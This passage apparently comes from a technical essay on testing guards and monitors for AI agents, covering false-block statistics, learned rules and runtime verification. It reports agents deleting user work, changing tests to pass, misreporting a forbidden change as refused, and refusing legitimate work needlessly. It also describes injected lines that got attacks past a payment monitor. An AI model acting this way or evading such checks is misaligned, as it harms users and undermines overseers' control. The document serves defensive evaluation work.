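The log did not contain enough information to judge either guard. For Guard 1, m is about 0.10, so harm would stay below 25% only if fewer than about 6% of the unknown runs ended in harm. The researchers had saved copies of the sandbox before risky steps, so they restored each copy at the point of the first block, refused the call and let the agent continue. About 35% of Guard 1's unknown runs then ended in harm, compared with about 17% for Guard 2. The researchers therefore rejected Guard 1 and approved Guard 2, and the live runs supported both decisions.

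A simpler replay that treated every refusal as the end of the run would have estimated Guard 1's harm rate at 24.45%, just low enough to approve it. Rerunning only the blocked runs took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions, not counting the calls used to record the original log.

This method requires a saved state that engineers can restore. That is practical for a folder of files or a test database, but they can't undo a bank transfer or an email that someone has read. For tools that take actions like these, engineers need a realistic simulation or a live trial to find out what the agent does after a rule blocks it.

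## Trial runs and the arithmetic of false blocks

In a live trial, engineers run the agent on the same tasks with and without a candidate rule and compare the results. Unlike replay, this shows whether, after a block, the agent finds a permitted way to finish, gives up or tries something worse. But every trial needs new runs of the agent, so engineers often have to judge a rule from a few dozen runs or fewer.

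### A trial of 26 candidate rules

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns rules from failures and adopts them only after a live trial. In its main test, the agent is a seller negotiating prices with simulated buyers. The Organizational Control Layer (OCL) checks each reply before the buyer sees it. Some checks are fixed, such as a minimum price, and others come from a "Constraint Bank", a store of learned rules in ordinary language that a language model applies. Learned rules can add restrictions but can't relax the fixed ones.

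The bank started empty. Qwen-plus, a model from Alibaba, played the seller against 60 hostile buyers. Twenty of them pressed for payment details, 20 tried to take over the seller's role (for example, by demanding unauthorised refunds), and 20 wasted time by reopening settled questions. Each rule then went through five stages:

1. **Failure.** A model acting as judge finds that a reply that reached the buyer broke the policy, for example by agreeing to payment outside the platform.
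2. **Candidate.** A model looks for the earliest visible cause in the dialogue and writes one general rule, quoting the words that support it.
3. **Trial.** The system adds the rule to a copy of the bank. It runs three hostile buyers of the same type and three ordinary buyers with the current bank, then runs the same six with the copy.
4. **Decision.** With the copy, no violation may reach a buyer, and the number of safe replies blocked may not rise. The rule must also stop at least one violation. Finally, the copy must either block more violations than the current bank or complete at least as many tasks. The model may revise a failed rule once.
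5. **Curation.** A fixed program checks that the rule has evidence from the dialogue and does not duplicate an existing one.

The failures led to 26 candidate families, each a rule and any revision of it. Three passed, all about privacy. The curation program accepted all three, so the experiment doesn't show whether curation is useful.

Of the 23 rejected families, 20 let at least one violation through in the trial, 13 blocked more safe replies, and 12 stopped nothing (some failed for several reasons). One rejected rule sensibly told the seller to refuse claims of authority such as "CTO approved", but it stopped none of the three violations in its trial.

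The ban on any remaining violation may also have excluded useful rules, because a rule that stops one kind of failure is still rejected if the buyer provokes another. The check for false blocks is much weaker, because a test with three ordinary buyers, like a replay on two successful runs, can easily miss an overly broad rule.

Shi and colleagues then froze the rules and tested them on new buyers. With Qwen-plus, they ran 45 hostile and 15 ordinary buyers three times per condition. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, they ran 18 hostile and 12 ordinary buyers twice. They counted an agreement as a valid deal only if it had no violation and no safe reply was blocked.

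| Agent and rules | Hostile negotiations with a violation | Ordinary negotiations with a false block | Agreements | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus, fixed checks only | 57.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-plus, one rule from each of the 26 families | 28.9% | 13.3% | 77.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-plus, the three accepted rules | 31.1% | 0% | 83.9% | 57.8% |
| Claude, fixed checks only | 52.8% | 0% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
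| Claude, one rule from each of the 26 families | 30.6% | 16.7% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude, the three accepted rules | 25.0% | 0% | 48.3% | 46.7% |

With Qwen-plus, the three accepted rules prevented nearly as many violations as the full set of 26, without its false blocks. But this is weak evidence for the selection process. The full set's false-block rate varied from 0% to 26.7% across the three repeats, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sets includes zero. Any three rules would also probably block less than the full set, so it would be fairer to compare the accepted rules with another set of three.

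The three rules also reduced the agreement rate with Qwen-plus from 99.4% to 83.9%. Some of the lost agreements involved violations, so losing them did no harm. Valid deals rose by 3.3 percentage points, but the interval runs from −11.6 to +18.3, so the rules could have increased or reduced valid deals.

The zero in the false-block column covers only ordinary buyers. In negotiations with hostile buyers, the three rules blocked 10 safe replies from Qwen-plus and 14 from Claude. Nine of Claude's 14 were in negotiations where the buyer tried to take over its role. The rules did not reduce Claude's violations there. Most of Claude's improvement came from privacy cases, where the number of negotiations with a violation fell from 11 of 12 to 3.

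The researchers had told the seller to be "deliberately vulnerable" and to agree to payment outside the platform, so these violation rates don't apply to a seller with normal instructions. Qwen-plus also judged the results after applying the learned rules. It was not told which condition it was judging, but it could misread the same reply in both roles.

A judge that reads only the dialogue can also miss harm. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) found that one family of models made a forbidden change while stating that it had refused. The transcript looked safe, and only comparing the database before and after the run revealed the change.

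OCL's second experiment avoids this problem by using a program to label the outcomes. A purchasing agent had ordered a product that was already on its way. The resulting rule blocks an order if an earlier one for the same product from the same supplier hasn't been delivered. It passed a trial with one risky and one ordinary scenario, and Shi and colleagues then tested it on 24 new scenarios with two other products. Duplicate orders fell from 12 of 12 risky cases to 0 of 12, and all 12 ordinary orders went through. The rule stops applying once the goods arrive, so it would allow a repeat order the next month. However, the program counted every second order of a pending product as a duplicate, so the test couldn't show whether the rule would wrongly block a deliberate top-up after a sudden rise in demand.

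### What a trial with no false blocks can establish

The three privacy rules blocked no safe reply in 45 negotiations with ordinary buyers. If a rule's true false-block rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 45, r is 6.4%.

The 45 runs are not fully independent because they involve only 15 buyers, each tested three times. A rule that blocks nothing in one negotiation will probably block nothing when the same buyer returns. If each buyer is counted only once, the limit rises to 18%.

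The right figure depends on how much repeated runs resemble one another. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. Khurdi measured a correlation of 0.21 for damage by business agents and cites 0.48 for scores on another benchmark. Neither figure describes false blocks, but they show how much the answer can change:

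| What counts as independent evidence | Highest plausible false-block rate |
|---|---|
| All 45 runs | 6.4% |
| Runs with a correlation of 0.21 (worth about 32) | 9.0% |
| Runs with a correlation of 0.48 (worth about 23) | 12.2% |
| The 15 buyers | 18.1% |

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* when they checked whether grading without network access wrongly rejects correct code. Grading this way rejected none of 59 patches, which puts the upper limit on the rejection rate at 4.95% if the patches are independent. But the patches came from only 25 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong rejection could be as high as 11.29%. Lowering the limit to 3% would take 99 independent cases without a rejection.

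All these limits apply only to the kinds of run included in the trial. For example, a trial of negotiations with ordinary buyers provides little evidence about customers who have a legitimate reason to mention a bank account.

Chance can also make a useless rule look effective, because an agent that sometimes does harm will often behave well anyway. Khurdi ran 20 business tasks between 8 and 32 times each with nine models and found no combination of model and task that caused damage every time. In the development tests, 13 combinations caused damage at least once, and a single run of these had, on average, an 80% chance of showing no damage. In a set of five combinations with other models, the chance was 57.5%.

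Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, three runs without any rule would all be clean about 60% of the time, and it would take 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. OCL's requirement that a rule actually stop a violation gives some protection against this kind of luck.

### Many rules and many calls

Small false-block rates add up as engineers add rules. If each of 20 independent rules wrongly stops 1% of clean runs, the share of clean runs with at least one false block is

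1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

The total is lower if the rules tend to block the same runs, and it cannot exceed 20%, the sum of the separate rates.

To guarantee a combined false-block rate below 1% by testing each of the 20 rules separately, an engineer would have to show that each one blocks at most 0.05% of clean runs. That takes about 6,000 clean runs per rule. Testing all 20 together takes only 299 clean runs, and the engineer can still use the guard's log to find which rule caused any false block.

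Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long series of calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks an agent's riskier actions against more than twenty block rules. Of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. If those errors were independent, a session with 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block.

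Reducing false blocks also let more unauthorised actions through. The system first applies a quick filter, which alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the calls. A slower check then reviews whatever the filter flags. On 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, the filter alone missed 6.6%, while the full system missed 17%. With so few examples, the full system's true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

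### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a guard with a low false-block rate can be wrong most of the time if harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. A guard that detects 90% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others produces:

- 9 correct blocks (90% of 10)
- 500 false blocks (0.5% of 99,990)

Only 9 of the 509 blocks are right, or 1.8%. In general, if π is the share of calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-block rate, the share of correct blocks is

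πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Raising d from 90% to 100% would add only one correct block. For half of the blocks to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless call blocked in 11,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about alarms for computer break-ins and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such systems.

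Detectors for hijacked agents have the same problem. One detector tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) ranked an attacked run above a run without an attack about 88% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of runs were attacked, and only 0.4% would be correct if 0.1% of runs were attacked.

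A rule learned from a specific incident can do much better, because it applies to few calls. Suppose the 100,000 calls include 60 hard resets, ten of which would destroy unsaved edits. A rule that applies only to hard resets can make at most 50 false blocks. If it stops nine of the harmful resets and five of the harmless ones, 64% of its blocks are correct.

Better information about the current state helps in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its classifier now receives the repository's Git status before commands such as `git reset --hard`. This information would help the classifier distinguish a harmless reset from the one that wiped the notes.

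A guard may be worth using even if few of its blocks are correct, as long as the harm it prevents is serious enough. In the example with 10 harmful calls, the guard makes about 56 false blocks for every correct one, so it is worthwhile if one harmful call does more damage than 56 false blocks. If a false block delays the agent by two minutes, the harm has to take at least about two hours to repair. That could easily be true of restoring a production database, but not of fixing a badly named file.

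False blocks do more damage when each one requires a person's approval, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline during a session is still a reason not to send every doubtful call to a person.

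### When blocking raises task success

A guard can make an agent more successful, even though it only takes options away. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. They wrote four deterministic checks, called gates, based on the airline's policy. These stop an agent from cancelling an ineligible booking, charging the wrong amount for bags, changing the number of passengers, or changing a record it has not read.

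Adding gates raised the task success of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repetition with three times as many runs. The gates helped because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without an error message. In 78% of the failures without gates, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem. Blocking the forbidden change kept the database correct and gave the agent a chance to do something else.

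The improvement came mostly from tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks could have been due to chance. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but in a single run.

The average hides large differences between gates. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with a correct solution to the task:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
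|---|---|---|
| Ineligible cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Change to an unread record | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Wrong baggage charge | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Change to passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered task success. An engineer who looked only at the overall gain would have kept the baggage gate too, although 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. The researchers used the same tasks in every trial, so the repetition rules out lucky runs but doesn't show how the gates would work on new tasks.

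Blocking helps less when there are few damaging calls to stop. On eight retail tasks whose tools already reject many forbidden changes, gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected attempts.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested five Qwen models on τ²-Bench with a guard written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Without the guard, only 28 of 1,390 runs contained forbidden calls that changed data. A guard that only refused calls lowered task success from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the guard also gave the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without a guard.

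A guard's measured effect also depends on how the benchmark counts success. The guard that Yu and colleagues compiled from written policies lowered retail success from 52.4% to 50.2%. But 52 of the 239 successful runs without the guard broke a policy, compared with 11 of the 229 with it. Counting only successes without a violation, the rate rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the guard. This gain almost disappears if one customer confirmation can cover several changes.

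On other tests, the same guard reduced success at harmless tasks by as much as 76 percentage points, mainly on tasks that require the agent to act on information it reads. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number, which appears only in the bill. A rule against paying accounts the user hasn't named will stop an attacker who plants a false number in the bill, but it will also stop the legitimate payment. Sankar and colleagues saw a similar loss when they allowed agents to read data but not change it. Success at harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% overall, but stayed almost the same in telecom, where tasks rarely required the agent to change data.

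### What the agent does after a block

How much a guard disrupts an agent's work depends partly on what happens after it refuses a call. Shi and colleagues isolated this effect with 50 hostile buyers and OCL's fixed checks. One version blocked a bad reply and let the negotiation continue. Another replaced the reply with a safe one, for example by raising a low price to the seller's minimum, and ran the checks again. Neither version let a violation through. Replacement raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 60% to 94% and cut the average length from 8.54 rounds to 3.08.

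This worked well because a minimum price gives the program an obvious correction. It was less successful in harder markets. When the buyer's and seller's limits were close together, 88% of deals were at a price within both limits with OCL, compared with 92% without it. With a very high opening price, the figures were 68% and 80%.

The model can also make the correction itself. Shi and colleagues compared OCL with ToolGuard, a system that turns company policies into code. With ToolGuard, the seller could rewrite each rejected reply once, and 74 of 120 rewrites passed the checks, compared with all 75 of OCL's replacements. But 92% of negotiations with ToolGuard ended in a valid deal, compared with 88% for OCL, a difference that was not significant. A failed rewrite did not end the negotiation, so the seller could try again in the next round.

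In customer service, Sankar and colleagues found that AI agents rarely completed a refused action properly. When the refusal gave no explanation, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 5.5% of cases. When it named the broken rule and included a hint, this rose to 9.1%, and blocked tool calls fell from 983 to 719. These percentages understate how often agents recovered, because some refused actions should never be carried out.

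A program could sometimes correct the call here as well. The researchers searched for small changes that would make a refused call allowed, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. They found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran this search on stored runs, so it is not yet clear how much it would help a working agent.

Recovery advice doesn't always help an agent. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested such advice after tool errors, which leave an agent in a similar position to a refused call. In the main experiment, the advice changed task success by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in three comparisons with a neutral reminder. A revised version did better on six related tasks, where 161 of 192 runs ended correctly, compared with 142 of 192 for neutral feedback. The wording of a refusal therefore needs its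 own test.

Agents can also fail to find a permitted route when there is one. In *Permission Denied* (2026), all the coding tasks remained solvable under a strict security policy, but success rates ranged from 72.5% to 65.1% across three policy conditions. Similarly, 55 of 300 runs with the learned guards in *AgentGuard* (2026) left legitimate work undone.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer way without working around the block. Anthropic says that a false block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than the loss of the whole session. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run, so repeated false blocks can still cut short an overnight task.

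## Whether a learned rule catches new variants of the failure

A rule that passes replay and a live trial has stopped failures much like the one it came from, but the next failure may involve a different command, tool or task. Most of the tests described so far give little evidence about such variants, because they repeat the same tasks, as in the three rounds Xiao and colleagues ran for AIR, or use new cases of the same few types.

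### How far a variant can be from the incident

The table shows how three versions of the lost-notes rule handle four variants of the failure, starting with the variant closest to the incident. One version matches the exact text `git reset --hard`. Another blocks any hard reset while an edit is unsaved. The broadest replaces the *reset* event with *discard*, meaning any action that discards unsaved work.

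| Variant | Example | Exact text | Hard reset while an edit is unsaved | Any action that discards unsaved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other wording or path | `git -C notes reset --hard` | misses | catches | catches |
| Another command with the same effect | `git checkout -- .` | misses | misses | catches |
| Harm spread over several calls | `git stash`, then `git stash drop` | misses | misses | catches if it tracks the stash |
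| New task with the same underlying mistake | A move fails, and the agent deletes the original folder | misses | misses | catches if it covers file deletion |

Some of these variants have happened. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public issue reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, a user typed "STOP" after Gemini CLI began making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a destructive `git checkout` to undo its changes without checking for unsaved work. In another, Claude Code tried to move some folders, and the move failed because the destination was not empty. The agent then deleted the originals with `rm -rf`, and five project folders were lost. The task had nothing to do with resets, but the agent made the same mistake of destroying the only copy of something without checking. Both accounts rest on the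 users' own reports.

A rule can also cover one way of accessing a file and miss another. One user kept safety rules in files inside project subfolders. Claude Code loaded them only when it opened a file with its file-reading tool, so they had no effect when it edited files through shell commands. In another case, Gemini CLI listed 14 deny rules as active but did not apply them to shell commands, even when a command matched a rule exactly, and the agent deleted a branch twice. Yan chose well-documented cases, so the cases show that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

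Narrow fixes can also miss similar failures. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the most common failure was outdated documentation. A check for files that must change together didn't prevent wrong counts of skills and scripts, and a later check for those counts didn't prevent references to retired scripts. Each time, the new form appeared within one to nine days.

### A broader event needs a better labeller

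Replacing *reset* with *discard* in the formula gives

G(discard → ¬(¬save S edit))

This catches `git checkout -- .`, but it still lets the agent stash its edits and then drop the stash. The stash counts as a save, so no edit counts as unsaved when the agent drops it. To catch this, the labeller (the program that assigns propositions to events) has to track where the only copy of each edit is. The labeller then does nearly all the checking, so the formula no longer needs to refer to history and becomes G ¬discard, "never discard unsaved work".

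The labeller has to predict what a command will do before it runs. `git checkout main` normally keeps local changes or refuses to switch branches, while `git checkout -- .` overwrites them. As with the database push, the labeller also needs to know the current state, because `git clean -fd` destroys nothing in a folder without untracked files. If the agent writes a reset into a script called `tidy.py` and then runs `python tidy.py`, the second call contains no Git command. No program can predict the effects of every script, so the guard needs a fallback, such as copying the changed files before any command the labeller can't classify.

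The definition of discarding unsaved work also needs a limit, because taken literally it includes an agent rewriting a paragraph it added a minute ago or deleting its own temporary file. A guard that blocked these actions would stop most editing. The labeller therefore has to distinguish work the user may still want from drafts nobody needs, and the files alone often do not show the difference.

### Fifteen rules from 461 failures

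Rules in ordinary language avoid some of this programming, because the model that reads them decides what counts as discarding work. *AgentGuard*, a September 2026 study by Dai and Wang, tested whether such rules help coding agents on new tasks. They started with 642 recorded failures from 382 tasks. Each task has ordinary steps in a code repository and one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Dai and Wang wrote rules from 461 failures in 282 of the tasks and kept the other 100 tasks for testing.

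Reviewers had already marked the faulty action in each trace. The system summarised that action, its context and its result, then turned the summary into a conditional rule. One example involves an agent that should fix a bug but changes the failing test instead:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Prohibition | Do not change the test to get around the failure |
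| Exception | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Alternative | Fix the code and run the test again |

The system then merged duplicates and absorbed narrow rules into broader ones if doing so restricted no additional legitimate work. This left 15 rules, or one for about every 31 failures. One of them requires the agent to check the target and its authority before a version-control action, preserve the user's changes and inspect the result. It names no command, so it applies to the lost notes whether the agent is about to reset, check out or drop a stash.

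In the test, Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of the 100 tasks three times without the rules and three times with them. With the rules, the agent first identified the type of work and then loaded only the rules for that type. Reviewers counted a run as abnormal if the agent went beyond the task, damaged the repository, recovered unsafely from an error, or reported something the evidence did not support. A run was a full success if the agent took no abnormal action, responded correctly to the planted problem, and completed all the legitimate work that was still possible.

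| Outcome | Without rules (300 runs) | With rules (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal run | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Without the rules, 74 tasks had at least one abnormal run. With them, 41 of these had none, and 33 still did. Three other tasks had abnormal runs only with the rules. Luck is unlikely to explain the 41 improved tasks, because the agent without rules behaved abnormally in 207 of its 222 runs on the 74 tasks. Failures with the rules were also fairly consistent, with 80 of 108 runs abnormal on the 36 affected tasks.

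The fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3. The rise in unnecessary refusals is much clearer, with an interval of 12.7 to 26.7 points. Full success still rose because it also required a correct response to the planted problem. All 100 tasks contained such a problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would help or hinder an agent on ordinary work.

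### How new the test tasks were

AgentGuard adds its rules to the model's instructions and doesn't intercept any action, so the agent can ignore them. When a run is still abnormal, either no rule covered the failure or the agent ignored one that did. The published results don't separate these two cases. Enforcing the rules might stop more of these failures, but a program can't easily check an instruction such as "preserve the user's changes".

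The three reviewers could see which runs had the rules, because the traces include the instructions. Each reviewer judged every run, and they agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). That makes careless errors less likely, but all three could have expected the rules to help.

Every run also used the same repository, Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. The results therefore provide no evidence about projects with other languages, tools or conventions.

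The training and test tasks came from the same generator, which is the most important limit on judging whether a learned rule catches new variants. That generator comes from *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 400 issue reports about three coding agents to extract 47 interaction patterns, such as "run a command, then check its output", and 128 action types, such as moving a file. *ABTest* then combined compatible pairs into 647 test cases. The AgentGuard study used the 382 cases in which reviewers had confirmed a failure.

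Dai and Wang put each task in either the rule-writing set or the test set, but the same pattern or action type could appear in both. If the 382 tasks were spread evenly, each action type would occur in about three tasks and each pattern in about eight. With a random split, about 93% of the test tasks would share their action type with a rule-writing task, and nearly all would share their pattern with one. The real spread is probably less even, but many test tasks must still have been new combinations of patterns and action types that appeared in the rule-writing set.

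The study offers some evidence that rules transfer between models. Dai and colleagues report that only 119 of the 642 failures came from Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, so the rules drew mostly on other agents and models. Similarly, the frozen negotiation rules reduced violations by Claude too.

### Rules about types of action

A monitor can also enforce a rule about a type of action, provided that a program can recognise the type. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos and colleagues tested five such rules on recorded runs, without running any agent. They wrote the rules by hand rather than deriving them from incidents, but the results show how far rules of this kind reach. The rules cover destructive actions, disabling a protection, payments, sending data out, and changing a device or a system's settings. Each requires an earlier approval. For destructive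 actions, the rule is

G(destructive(a) → once approved(a))

The researchers used recordings from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a sequence of tool calls that mostly look harmless on their own but end with a harmful step.

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
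| AgentDojo, GPT-4o runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

STAC has no harmless runs, so its 71.8% has no matching false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, the false-alarm rate is too high for a guard that blocks calls. If 2% of runs contained a successful attack, only about 4.7% of the flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these general rules to select runs for human review.

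The temporal part of the rules had almost no effect, because the recordings rarely contain approvals. Explicit approval events appear in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs and in only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks. Without them, the rule "a destructive action needs approval" flags every destructive action, as a simple keyword list would. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so the user has no chance to approve a proposed action. Approvals are easier to find in τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, where 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before a call that changes data.

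The STAC result is also weaker evidence about multi-call harm than it seems. In 297 of the 347 detected attacks, the monitor first raised an alarm at the final, harmful call. A guard could still block that call, but the monitor had detected a risky type of call rather than the sequence leading to it. Another 136 attacks ended in an action outside all five types, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry.

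The labeller caused further errors. It sorted tools by words in their names and agreed fully with hand labels on 47 of 54 tools. An early version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but those letters also occur in "slack". Adding a user to the messaging service Slack therefore counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

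Replacing the automatic labels with the hand labels raised detection across AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%. A rule that covers too many legitimate actions needs a more specific condition, because better labels can't correct it.

### An opponent who adapts

For payments, Kekatos and colleagues revised the rule to flag a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison used only 25 harmless runs, but the pattern held across other models. In a pool of 700 harmless runs, the revised rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

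An opponent who knows the rule can exploit the same condition. The researchers took the 403 recorded attacks that the rule had flagged and added one line to each, naming the attacker's account in the format of an ordinary account record. This made the recipient look familiar, and the rule then missed 94% of the attacks. The same trick got 99% of 203 attacks past a similar rule for email recipients.

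Under the repaired rule, a recipient counted as trusted only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. None of the planted lines worked against this rule, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The weak and repaired rules gave identical results on recordings without planted lines, so only an adversarial test could distinguish them.

A guard against lost notes that counts a save only after it receives the commit's result is also protected from a planted line such as "all changes saved".

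The test covered four wordings of the planted line, and the researchers did not look for new ways around the repaired rule. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the rule. A stronger test would show the attacker the repaired rule and allow several more attempts to get around it.

### Guards built from a list of failure types

Engineers can also build guards from common types of failure instead of specific incidents. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, and sorts agents' errors into five types: choosing the wrong tool, giving wrong or missing arguments, omitting a required call, repeating a call, and making calls in the wrong order.

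They then built three guards. One checks a call's arguments, another looks for required tools the agent skipped, and the third looks for unnecessary calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does all three checks before a call runs. If it finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan up to twice before the guard blocks the call.

Without the guards, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 tasks. With them, it completed 30 of those 151 (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 tasks it had completed before (0.5%). The agent might have completed some of the 30 on a second attempt anyway, but if luck played a large part, it would probably also have failed more of the 429. The guards raised the scores of all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points.

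The low rate of false blocks is encouraging, but the experiment is weak evidence on whether the guards would catch new variants. Naik and colleagues designed the guards after studying failures on this benchmark, then tested them on the same one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a guard, helped write the tasks and judged the results, so it could make the same mistake as guard and as judge. Even under these favourable conditions, about four in five of the original failures remained.

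### What a convincing test would hold out

A test of whether a rule catches new variants has to use failure mechanisms that were not used to write the rule. For example, an engineer could write the rule from Git commands that overwrite unsaved edits, then test it on a failed move followed by a deletion. Public reports can supply further cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues 547 safety failures of coding agents, 134 of which involved destructive operations. In one, an agent deleted 23 days' work, 3,421 lines of working code, and added only replacements that did not work. A guard that recognises dangerous Git commands would miss this if the agent made the changes with its ordinary editing tool.

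A rule learned from shell commands should also be tested on file editors and database clients that can cause the same loss. *UniGuard* (2026) follows this principle with a small model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour. It tests the model on agent trace formats and written policies that were absent from the training data.

The environment can also change while the task stays the same. One task in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) requires an agent to restore lost website edits, including an updated biography. Normally, Git reports conflicting versions and waits for the agent to choose. In the modified environment, Git reuses an old decision to keep the earlier biography and marks the file as ready to save. In two runs with Kimi-2.6, the agent read the notice about this. It restored the missing text in one run but accepted Git's status and saved the old biography in the other. A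 rule such as "never commit while a file has an unresolved conflict" would have allowed that mistake, because Git no longer reported a conflict.

Each held-out failure also needs a harmless counterpart, as in AIR's household tests. For the failed move, this could be deleting the original folder after the move succeeds.

Evaluators should count mechanisms as well as runs, because runs of one mechanism, like repeated negotiations with one buyer, are not independent. Suppose a guard stops all 100 runs in a test with five new mechanisms. If each mechanism counts only once, the guard could still miss up to 45% of new mechanisms by the formula used for false blocks (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 mechanisms without a miss.

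## Keeping, revising and retiring rules

A guard that passed every test before deployment can later stop being useful. A new version of a tool may rename the command the guard checks for, a new model may no longer make the mistake the guard prevents, or a later rule may conflict with the guard. Engineers rarely get as clear a reason to remove a rule as an incident gives them to add one.

### Six weeks of fixes in one repository

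The repository where the agent lost the notes has an unusually full record of what happens to fixes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used it for a job search, language study and personal administration, and three agent tools edited it under one set of rules. From 4 September to 15 October 2026, the policy was to log every repeatable failure with its fix. The resulting ledger lists 118 failures, all but three from those six weeks.

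Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed 23 failures by adding or editing a written rule and 38 with code, such as a hook or a check that runs before each commit. The other 57 fixes corrected the affected document without adding a rule.

| Kind of failure | Total | Same kind recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
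| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All others | 44 | 15 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 (83%) recurred. This is not the failure rate of the rules, because nearly half of the fixes added no rule and "the same kind" of failure is a broad category. The study also counted a recurrence as soon as it happened, but counted a failure as not recurring only after at least seven days without one. For 53 of the 71 unknown cases, the study ended before those seven days had passed.

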